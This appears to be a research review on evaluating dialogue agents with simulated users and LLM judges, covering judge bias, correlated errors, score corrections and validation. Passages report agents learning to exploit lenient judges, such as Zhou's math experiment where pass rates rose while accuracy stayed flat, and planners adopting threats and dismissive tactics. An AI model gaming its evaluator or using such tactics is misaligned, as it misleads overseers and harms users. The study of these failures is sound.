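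People preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator over the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time.

Suh and colleagues trained assistants with different user simulators and had language models judge them on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. An assistant trained with their best prompted simulator, which also had a persona, beat the untrained assistant 61.3% of the time. Replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the considerably stronger Qwen3-32B as the simulator raised this only to 63.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Among fine-tuned simulators, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. They suggest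 that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns human behaviour more accurately. None of these simulators was a frontier model, so the results don't rule out a gain from using one.

The study also tested the assistants with simulators they hadn't trained with, which is closer to what an evaluator does. The same judges scored every conversation out of 100. With the simplest prompted user, the assistant trained with that user scored 88.5 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7. With a second fine-tuned user that neither had met in training, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. Scores were higher with the prompted user, and a difference between the assistants that people had noticed almost disappeared. The untrained assistant scored 68.5 with the prompted user and 61.1 with the second fine-tuned user.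 In this case, the more human-like user was a harder test and better separated good assistants from bad ones.

*MIMESIS* reports a similar benefit for training. Agents that practised with MIMESIS-9B averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. All nine users in that test were simulated, so the result is weaker evidence than Suh and colleagues' study. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that training a simulator on real conversations can also make it a better rater. Its simulators privately assess the assistant before they reply, and their ratings correlated more strongly with real users' ratings than those of prompted simulators did.

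### What a stronger model does improve

A stronger model is usually better at conveying the details of a complex task, which explains why prompted assistants beat most of the fine-tuned simulators on that measure in Gul and colleagues' tests. But even strong models sometimes omit details. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' sessions, the profile specified an 8K image, but Sonnet 5 dropped the requirement and approved a picture with about a sixteenth as many pixels.

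Changing the test can also make the simulated user more reliable. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted simulated users' errors in two kinds of customer service. In the retail tasks, where the simulated customer relies on written instructions, the error rate was 40% and the critical error rate was 12%. In new telephone-support tasks, the rates were 16% and 6%. The simulated customer in these tasks has a mock phone and can check its status bar or switch off airplane mode when the agent asks, so it can read the phone's state instead of inventing it. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the mock phone may not account for the whole improvement.

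Emotional support simulations have no equivalent of the mock phone, so how much comfort a simulated patient needs before the fear subsides still depends largely on the model. None of these studies compared this with how real patients respond.

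## What goes wrong when one model is both user and judge?

In an emotional-support test, the simulated patient writes most of the evidence that the judge reads. When one model plays both roles, a mistaken idea of what comforts people can therefore affect the score twice. For example, the model might treat a few kind words as enough for someone about to lose a job. It would then report, as the patient, that the fear has eased, and accept that quick recovery as realistic when it judges the conversation.

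Using a different model as the judge would remove only part of this error. Suppose an agent offers nothing but reassurance in 100 conversations where a human patient would have felt no better. The simulated patient reports relief in 30 of them, and a judge that runs on the same model passes all 30. A judge that runs on another model might doubt the recovery in 10 of those cases but pass the other 20, because the transcripts show a patient who feels better.

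The judge agrees with the patient in all 30 cases, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the patient's relief was realistic. It would be evidence only if the judge were less likely to agree when the relief was unrealistic. Human labels don't fully solve the problem, because people who read the same transcripts also see a patient who claims to feel better.

*Enjoy Your Talk* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulated user and judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Gemini as judge but not as user, on fewer than 50 dialogues, the average scores for empathy and two similar qualities fell by 11 to 13 points out of 100. The score for the user's satisfaction with the outcome fell by only 1.8. The paper recommends satisfaction as the best score for comparisons between papers because it is so stable. But a conversation stops early once the simulated user reports twice in a row that it has reached its goal,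 so both judges often read a conversation that ended because the user was content. The judges may therefore agree on satisfaction because of how the simulated user behaves, not because they are accurate.

A written standard of success limits the problems caused by using one model as both user and judge. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni et al., 2026) describes a customer-service test at PayPal in which GPT-5 plays the customer, imitates the company's software, keeps track of the customer's account and judges the result. Each scenario states the customer's facts and the expected final state of the account, so the judge can compare the conversation with a standard that neither role made up. The judge agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. When the researchers deleted some of the facts, the simulated customer and software invented more.

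### Which role caused the drop?

Suppose a tester replaces an old model with a new one in both roles, and an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 40%. These two numbers can't show whether the new user or the new judge was responsible. To find out, the tester has to run the two mixed combinations as well. With invented results, the success rates might be:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
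| Old simulated user | 80% | 70% |
| New simulated user | 65% | 40% |

With the old judge, the new user lowers the score by 15 points. With the old user, the new judge lowers it by 10. If these effects simply added up, changing both would give 55%. The result is 15 points lower than that, and this difference is the interaction:

$$I = (s_{\text{new,new}} - s_{\text{new,old}}) - (s_{\text{old,new}} - s_{\text{old,old}}) = (40-65)-(70-80) = -15$$

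The first word in each subscript is the user and the second is the judge. An interaction like this could arise if the new patient often writes guarded replies that the old judge accepts and the new judge rejects, while the old patient rarely writes such replies. The interaction can also be positive. If the new judge already rejects the old patient's implausible recoveries, a more realistic patient removes some of the same false successes, and the combined fall is smaller than the sum of the separate falls.

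The fall from 80% to 40% could also come from the judge alone or the simulated user alone. If the judge caused all of it, the tester could keep the old simulated user and rescore the saved conversations. If the simulated user caused it, the tester would need to have every agent talk to the new one.

The table needs two sets of conversations rather than four, because both judges can read the same ones. This is harder with Deng and colleagues' procedure, because a lenient judge ends a conversation early and the stricter judge then has no later turns to assess. The tester can avoid this by running every conversation to the turn limit and then showing both judges each partial transcript. Sharing the conversations also reduces noise. With 130 separate conversations in each cell, the standard error of the interaction would be about 8 points, so an interaction of −15 could be due to chance.

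Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used a crossed design of this kind to test the safety of chatbots in Norwegian. A model called the auditor plays a user who tries to draw out unsafe behaviour, and a judge grades how serious any failure is. The researchers varied the chatbot, the auditor and the judge, and had different judges grade the same transcripts. They measured each factor's influence by partial η², which compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation that no factor explains. (The values needn't add up to 1.)

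| Factor | Local models only | GPT-5 added as auditor and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot under test | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Stronger auditors lowered the scores of both safe and unsafe chatbots. The better judges disagreed mainly about the general level of the scores, and much of that disagreement cancels out when a tester compares two chatbots. Changing the auditor, however, changed the comparisons. If this carries over to ordinary dialogue tests, the choice of simulated user deserves at least as much care as the choice of judge. But an auditor that looks for failures differs from an ordinary simulated user, and the test had only eight scenarios. The statistical analysis also adds up the three effects without an interaction term, so it can't show whether a particular pairing of auditor and judge causes problems.

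The results do support the worry about weak judges. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had graded as serious failures. For the judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, the figure was about 10%. The standard was GPT-5 rather than a panel of people, so some of the remaining disagreement could be due to GPT-5's mistakes.

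Some testers already use several models in each role. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as simulated users and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o as judges. According to the paper, testing one provider costs about $220, and the cost grows with every extra pair of user and judge.

### Three models in three roles

*Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four dialogue planners: PPDPP, DPDP, Yu and colleagues' search method, and TRIP, which tries to infer the user's state of mind. GPT-4.1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model filled the roles of agent, user and judge in every possible combination. That makes 27 assignments for each planner, and 324 experiments across bargaining, emotional support and persuasion.

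For each experiment, the researchers recorded how often the planner chose each strategy. They then used a convergence score to compare these distributions. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A score of 1 means two planners chose strategies in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means their choices hardly overlapped.

Changing the simulated user altered the planners' choices most, with convergence scores of only 0.2 to 0.4 in bargaining and 0.1 to 0.3 in emotional support. Changing the agent's model usually gave scores of 0.5 to 0.7. Changing the judge gave scores of 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the task, but the paper contradicts itself about which task was most sensitive. It reports the low score for persuasion and the high one for emotional support, then explains why judges should agree more in persuasion.

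The user's large influence probably includes some of the coupling between the roles. The judge reads what the user writes, so changing the user model also changes the judge's evidence, whereas changing the judge doesn't affect how the user reacts to a given reply. Nine of the 27 assignments used the same model as user and judge, so the data could show whether sharing a model has an effect of its own. Huang and colleagues report only the separate influence of each role.

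Giving the simulated users varied personalities didn't help. Huang and colleagues scored how strongly planners favoured particular strategies, with and without these personas, in 36 settings. The score was higher with personas in all 36. The paper reports that the difference was not statistically significant. That is surprising for such a consistent pattern, though the settings share models and planners and so aren't independent. Huang and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a user more predictable. If a "logical" donor always responds to facts, the planner can learn to supply facts.

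The planners also learned tactics that few people would want. Huang and colleagues added options such as threats in bargaining and playing down the problem in emotional support, with GPT-4.1 running the simulation. Over ten rounds of training, the two planners they followed chose these options increasingly often, and success rates often rose at the same time. In one conversation, a buyer warned that the seller might end up paying movers to clear the space, then offered "$420 right now or no deal". The seller had earlier asked for $550 but accepted. Huang and colleagues blame the simulated seller's compliance. That may be right, but many human sellers would also take $420 for a sofa set that nobody else wanted.

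These results measure which strategies the planners chose, not whether their success rates were accurate. Low convergence shows that planners learn different strategies from different simulated users. No people took part in the conversations, so the experiment can't show which strategies would have worked on people, or which of the 27 assignments gave the most realistic score.

### When an agent learns from the judge

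An agent that trains on a judge's verdicts can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct one. Training then made it more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted. A hidden check, not used in training, compared the final answers with the correct ones.

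After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's passes and changed nothing else, the pass rate didn't inflate, so the judge's verdicts were the cause. Accuracy was low by design because the model had to answer in a short format without reasoning first.

One might expect another judge to notice. Zhou had several models judge the same answers from before and after the training, and the table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each accepted:

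| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The larger and unrelated judges would also have reported progress where there was none. Training against all three families at once made the problem worse because the model learned to satisfy all three. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in training then accepted 85% of the wrong answers. Evaluating an agent with a different judge from the one used to train it therefore gives only a little protection.

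The more often the agent is right, the less a lenient judge can inflate its score. In the leniency formula, the judge's score can exceed the true success rate by no more than the share of failures, because it can only wrongly pass failures. At 20% accuracy, inflation can reach 80 points, and Zhou observed 74. When a similar model could reason before answering, its base accuracy was about 84% and inflation was only 9 points. Low accuracy doesn't always lead to inflation. In a repeat with a Gemma model, it appeared in three of five training runs.

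Selecting outputs that a judge favors can inflate its scores even without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each programming problem and picked one that the judge accepted. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the rate at which programs passed their tests. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, although the chosen programs were hardly better. DPDP similarly tries out strategies on a simulated user and keeps those that score well.

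Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown was a simple and effective remedy for the mathematics problems. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the instructions only told it to recompute the solution. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, and with programming it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

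The mechanism should also apply to dialogue, though the numbers may differ. PPDPP learns from its judge's verdicts, and DialogXpert used one model in every role during self-play, so both could learn to exploit the evaluator. An agent could also raise its score by finding words that move the simulated patient, even if the judge reads the transcript perfectly. Zhou's experiments had no simulated user, so they didn't test this. The remedy can't be applied directly, because it relies on a final answer that a program can match exactly, and a therapy session has none.

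A much stronger judge may do better than Zhou's results suggest. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks a dialogue model learned from a small judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but adding a length-based reward to the training only led to new tricks. The gap between that small judge and Opus is far larger than the gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B.

### Do capable models share their mistakes?

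Using two different models as user and judge helps only if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

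In the simplest version, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that each get 80% right would be expected to match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they actually match on 84%, $\kappa$ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

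In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Self-preference is thus part of a wider bias toward similar models, and excluding the judge's own family doesn't fully remove that bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that judges overrate less accurate models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

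Larger judges were generally less biased towards similar models. But when Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, pairing two of the strongest models gives less independence than it appears to. This evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, and may not apply to models' ideas about what comforts people.

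Newer studies of judging panels show how much shared error can cost. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which means nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

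The formula also shows why a second model is still better than a second copy of the same one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a correlation of about 0.95 between repeated calls to one Qwen3 judge, which makes two calls equivalent to 1.03 independent judges. Two different models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 1.44. These numbers are only a rough guide to the two-role case, because a simulated patient isn't a second judge of a finished transcript.

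### Letting the simulated person give the score

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and combines the two roles on purpose, having a simulated person rate its own feelings. Each of the 100 test cases gives the person a personality, a recent event, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen or to hear that they weren't at fault. After each reply from the agent, the model reasons about how the person's mood would change, updates a numerical emotion score and then writes the person's answer. The final emotion score is the agent's result.

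There is a good case for using one model as both user and judge. An outside judge sees only what the simulated user writes, and a polite "thank you" can come from a user who feels no better. The model playing the user also has access to the hidden intention and keeps a private score, so it can write a polite reply while recording dissatisfaction. In emotional support, what matters is how the user feels, and researchers who study human users normally ask the users themselves. The design also avoids implying that a second evaluator has confirmed the result.

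To check the emotion scores, four annotators judged whether the person's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations, using the same information as the model. The model agreed with an individual annotator 85.3% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. They rated the model's reasoning as reasonable in 89.5% of cases. This is decent evidence that the mood moves in a believable direction, but it doesn't show that the size of the change is right. If a kind remark should raise the score by 5 points and the model raised it by 20, it would still pass this check. The annotators were also imagining someone else's feelings, not reporting their own.

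The paper's other validation is weaker. The emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire that counsellors use to assess relationships, and at 0.79 with ratings of empathy in the conversation. But DeepSeek-V3 gave both sets of ratings and also played the person. The correlations show that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself, which can't confirm the emotion scores.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also changed the model that plays the person. The average score across the tested agents was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5, 63.9 with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. They noticed that GPT-4o gave higher scores to superficial reassurance like "Everything will be fine!" than DeepSeek-V3 did. This difference is a reason to expect some benefit from using a different model as the judge. The rankings of the agents changed much less, with correlations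 between 0.84 and 0.94.

Self-preference may also have affected these results. When Gemini 2.5 replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated person, agents gained 12 points on average and Claude 3.7 with reasoning gained 13, but Gemini 2.5 with reasoning gained 22. *EIBench* (2026) reports the same bias more directly in a similar test of emotional support. Its two simulated users, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each gave their own model a higher score. Without those self-scored models, their rankings correlated with each other at 0.93. Their correlation with a ranking by people was lower, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Part of the difference came from how the agents presented themselves, as people liked Gemini's habit of writing "let's figure this out together".

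A simulated person's weaknesses matter more when an agent trains on that person's reactions. *RLVER* (2025) uses the emotion score as a training reward and compares two versions of the simulated person. The receptive version may respond well to general encouragement even if the agent ignores the person's goal, while the challenging version responds well only when the agent addresses that goal. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found that training on simulated users' reactions can shift an agent's standard for deciding who is at fault in a conflict between people. The effect depends on the simulated user rewarding replies that people seeking validation prefer. Qwen3.6 was both the simulated user and one of the judges in that study, but a Gemma judge and two human annotators independently checked the verdicts.

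## How can a simulator and judge be validated?

A tester who replaces both the simulated user and the judge can find out what each replacement did in four steps:

1. Score the same saved conversations with the old judge and the new one.
2. Have people label a random sample of those conversations without seeing any verdicts, and work out each judge's error rates.
3. Run every agent again with each simulated user.
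4. Have people talk to the agents on some of the same cases, and compare the results.

The cost rises along the way. Rescoring needs no new conversations, while the last step needs participants.

### Old conversations, new judge

Rescoring saved conversations with different judges isolates the judge's effect if the conversations run to the turn limit and each judge works exactly as it does in the test, for example by giving a verdict after every turn.

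The prompt should stay fixed at first, because it can matter more than the model. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat team, 2025) tested agents on food delivery, restaurant and travel tasks. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a hand-written checklist for each task, with items such as "restaurant within 500m", and a task counted as a success only if the agent met every item. On conversations by an agent built on GLM-4.5, the judge reported a success rate of 20% with the checklist and 91% without it. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its verdicts when it had the checklist and 22% when it didn't.

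Rescoring the same conversations with a different judge can't by itself show which judge is better. The *VitaBench* judge normally read long conversations in overlapping segments. When it read each one whole, the success rate only changed from 20% to 19%, but agreement with the annotators fell from 95% to 90%. The judge made twice as many errors, but wrong passes and wrong failures largely cancelled out in the success rate.

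### Blind human labels

Labellers should answer the same question as the judge about the same stretch of conversation, without knowing which agent took part or what any judge decided. At least two people should label some of the conversations independently. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Most of the agreement was on conversations in which neither found a defect. Even careful readers miss problems, so human labels used as a reference standard can be wrong.

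Agreement also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. The agreement figures for *VitaBench* suggest that the annotators passed about 15% of the tasks and the judge passed 20%, and that nearly all the judge's errors were false positives. If so, the judge passed only about 6% of the tasks that the annotators failed, but a quarter of the tasks it passed were failures.

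The tester must validate the verdict that determines whether a conversation is flagged. In the coffee system, an automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect. Validating the notes would therefore have made the gate seem much more reliable than it was.

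Testers can also create conversations whose correct verdict they know in advance. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) did this for maths tutoring in *SIT-Eval*. They wrote 12 rules, such as not solving the problem for the student, and instructed a model playing the tutor to follow or break particular rules. Three experts checked 100 of the 500 resulting dialogues and found fewer than 1% of the items faulty. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the right verdict 84.4% of the time, and it was too strict about 2.4 times as often as it was too lenient. Its accuracy ranged from 100% on responding to the student's emotions to 72% on adapting an explanation. It was too strict on six rules and too lenient on three, so a single error rate would describe it poorly.

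This kind of test is a cheap way to reject a bad judge before paying for labels. But it probably overstates how accurate a good judge is, because a tutor told to break a rule is likely to break it more obviously than one that does so by mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the student's and tutor's lines, so it was judging its own text.

Mussabayev and colleagues checked for self-preference by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rescore the two best tutors. Claude scored 84.3% and Gemini 79.0%. The paper calls this the original 5-point gap, but its main table has Claude ahead by 82% to 73%. Claude still ranked first, but its lead apparently shrank from 9 points to about 5 when Claude was no longer the judge.

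A tester who uses labels to improve the judge's prompt has to measure the result with different labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that was tuned on 10 cases and came to fit those cases instead of human judgement in general.

### Correcting the success rate

Once the error rates are known, the leniency model can run backwards. If $o$ is the observed success rate and $s$ the true one, then

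$$o = s\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-s)\cdot\text{FPR} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad s = \frac{o-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes the judge passes successes more often than failures. If a judge passes everything, both rates are 1 and the formula gives 0/0, so no correction is possible for a gate like the one in the coffee system.

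Suppose a judge passes 60% of an agent's 1,000 conversations. People label another 100 conversations, chosen at random from the same test, and count 50 successes and 50 failures. The judge passes 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures, so its true-positive rate is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.30. The corrected success rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

The error rates are themselves estimates, and the interval has to include their uncertainty. With $n$ judged conversations, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, the variance is approximately

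$$\text{Var}(\hat s) = \frac{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-\hat s)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat s^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

More conversations shrink only the first term in the numerator. The denominator magnifies all three terms, and it does so most when the judge discriminates poorly. For the example, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Method | Estimate | Interval |
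|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 60% | 57–63% |
| Corrected, if the error rates were known exactly | 50% | 45–55% |
| Corrected, with error rates from 100 labels | 50% | 36–64% |
| The 100 human labels alone | 50% | 40–60% |
| Labels and verdicts, optimally weighted | 50% | 42–58% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the corrected estimate. Correcting the 1,000 verdicts with 100 labels also gives a less precise estimate than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction can be more precise than the labels alone only if that accuracy exceeds about 85%. Even at 90%, it is more precise only when the agent's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between chatbots met the condition for the correction to improve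 precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

The last row of the table uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the human success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates in the two sets:

$$\hat s = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(o_{\text{all}} - o_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Dorner and colleagues analysed the version of this correction with $\lambda = 1$. In the example, the best weight is about 0.57. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples even the version with $\lambda = 1$ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

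One advantage of the older Rogan–Gladen formula is that the labelled conversations need not have the same success rate as the test. Suppose the labels come from an easier set of cases, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the judge's error rates are unchanged. The judge would pass 78% of that set, so the adjustment with $\lambda = 1$ would give 62% for the test, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 50%. When the labelled conversations are a random sample from the test itself, the weighted method is the better choice.

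### When the error rates change

Correcting one agent's score with judge error rates measured on another agent can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose the agent in the example is A, and a second agent, B, truly succeeds in only 40% of conversations. The judge passes 90% of successes for both agents, but B's warm replies lead it to pass 45% of B's failures, compared with 30% of A's. B's observed score is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 63%. Correcting it with A's error rates gives (0.63 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 55%. B is 10 points worse than A, but it appears 3 points better before the correction and 5 points better after it.

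*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case on biology exam questions, where correcting the judge's verdicts increased the error. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a difference in pass rates of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The weighted method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

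Each agent therefore needs its own labels, at least until the tester has shown that the judge treats the agents alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, but none of the labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4's error rates carry over to such pairs, which the paper describes as plausible but untested.

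Error rates can also change while an agent trains. If an agent's true success rate stays at 50% and the judge keeps accepting 90% of its successes, but the share of its failures that the judge accepts rises from 30% to 60%, its observed score rises from 60% to 75%. Correcting both scores with the old error rates gives 50% and 75%, a gain of 25 points even though the agent hasn't improved. Zhou's maths experiment shows that false-positive rates can rise this much. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) set each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. During training, the judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on unseen problems stayed flat or fell. If an agent learns from a judge, the judge's error rates therefore need to be estimated again after training, using fresh labels.

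### Validating the simulated user

All of these corrections estimate how human readers would judge conversations with the simulated user, not how often the agent would succeed with real users.

The third step is to run every agent with both the old and the new simulated user, several times per case. Together with the rescoring, these runs fill in the two-by-two table that separates the effects of user and judge. *VitaBench* used four runs per task, which reduced the squared error of the success rate by 77.5% compared with one run. Some of the new conversations also need labels, since a judge may make different mistakes when the user writes differently.

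Human readers can check whether a simulated user follows its instructions. For *VitaBench*, two annotators read 100 conversations and gave the GPT-4.1 user 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to the facts it was given. On another 100 conversations, ratings of how well it kept to its assigned personality averaged 9.34. Despite these high scores, *VitaBench* attributed about 9% of the 76 failures it examined from one agent to the simulated user. The ratings also don't measure whether a real customer would have behaved as the instructions describe.

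Using a model to rate the realism of a simulated user is much riskier. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score the user's side of conversations from 0 to 1. Two simulated users averaged 0.845 and 0.851, while the users in a reference set of human-written dialogues averaged 0.737, or 0.772 without the one-line items. On realism alone, the simulators scored about 0.76 and the reference dialogues 0.58. A tester who trusted these scores would conclude that the simulated users were more realistic than the human-written ones.

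Gholami and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The reference dialogues were often shorter and came from a different assistant with different tools, and the scoring favors long, cooperative exchanges. But people often write briefly and leave things out, so a developer who tuned a simulator to raise this score could easily make it less like a real user.

The judge's scores also barely reflected vagueness. As a simulated user, GPT-4o-mini mentioned about half as many names and other specific details per message as Qwen3-32B did, and 43% of GPT-4o-mini's messages contained none. The two models' overall scores were still nearly the same, presumably because a user that gives fewer details has fewer chances to make a mistake.

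The fourth step is therefore hard to skip if the aim is to predict success with people. The participants should work on a random selection of the test cases with at least two of the agents, so that the tester can compare rankings as well as success rates. Participants should also report whether they reached their goal. Labellers should read these conversations too, because the judge's error rates on simulated conversations may not apply to conversations with people.

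A small sample can reliably detect only large problems. With 100 human and 100 simulated conversations, a tester would detect a true gap of 20 points more than 80% of the time, but a gap of 10 points only about 30% of the time. Emotional support is the hardest of the tasks to validate because participants would ideally have a problem of their own.

### Database checks and extra judges

A database check should replace the judge whenever the database records the outcome being tested, such as a refund, a booking or an agreed price, provided that the expected result is correct. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) uses both methods to evaluate a commercial chat agent. A program extracts the numbers from the agent's replies to data questions and compares them with the database, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores qualities such as relevance and clarity.

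Some goals, such as making a good recommendation, don't change the database, which is partly why *VitaBench* uses checklists. The final record may also not show how the agent reached the result. If a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms an order containing milk, the database will show a correctly placed order.

Several judges, ideally in rotation, are worth using when no such check exists and either the agents' scores are close or some agents share a model family with the judge. If one agent leads by 30 points, a single validated judge is enough. Human labels should usually come before a larger panel, because without them a tester can see that judges disagree but not which is right. The labels can also be reused for any number of judges. Fiedler notes that a tester who changes the judge only has to run the new one on the conversations people have already labelled.

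### What a paper has to report

Two success rates are comparable only if the same procedure produced them, and small details of the procedure can matter a great deal.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the user and judge models, with temperature and reasoning settings | Two versions of GPT-3.5 gave one LDPP variant 62.3% and 25.0% |
| Full prompts, including personas and checklists | Removing the checklist raised one *VitaBench* score from 20% to 91% |
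| The value of each answer, the threshold, and whether equalling it counts | Ten answers of "better" pass or fail PPDPP's test depending on the wording |
| The turn limit, and how failures count in the average length | The same ten conversations can average four turns or six |
| Both error rates for each agent, with the number of labels | Shared error rates can reverse a comparison |
| Raw and corrected scores, with intervals | The raw interval can be narrow and wrong |

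Fiedler's checklist adds that a paper should state which sources of randomness its intervals cover, such as the choice of cases, the labelled sample and repeated runs by the judge. Papers should also state how they count technical failures. In *SIT-Eval*, GPT-5 scored 75% as a tutor with a short prompt and 62% with a detailed one. But 265 of its 650 replies to the detailed prompt were empty, so the lower score is weak evidence of how well it taught.

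Above all, researchers who change an evaluator have to rerun the baselines instead of copying old scores. If rerunning every method is too expensive, it is better to rerun a few strong ones and leave the rest out of the table.

Researchers should also publish the full conversations. Others could then score the old transcripts with a new judge without paying to run the agents again, even after a company has withdrawn the model that played the user.
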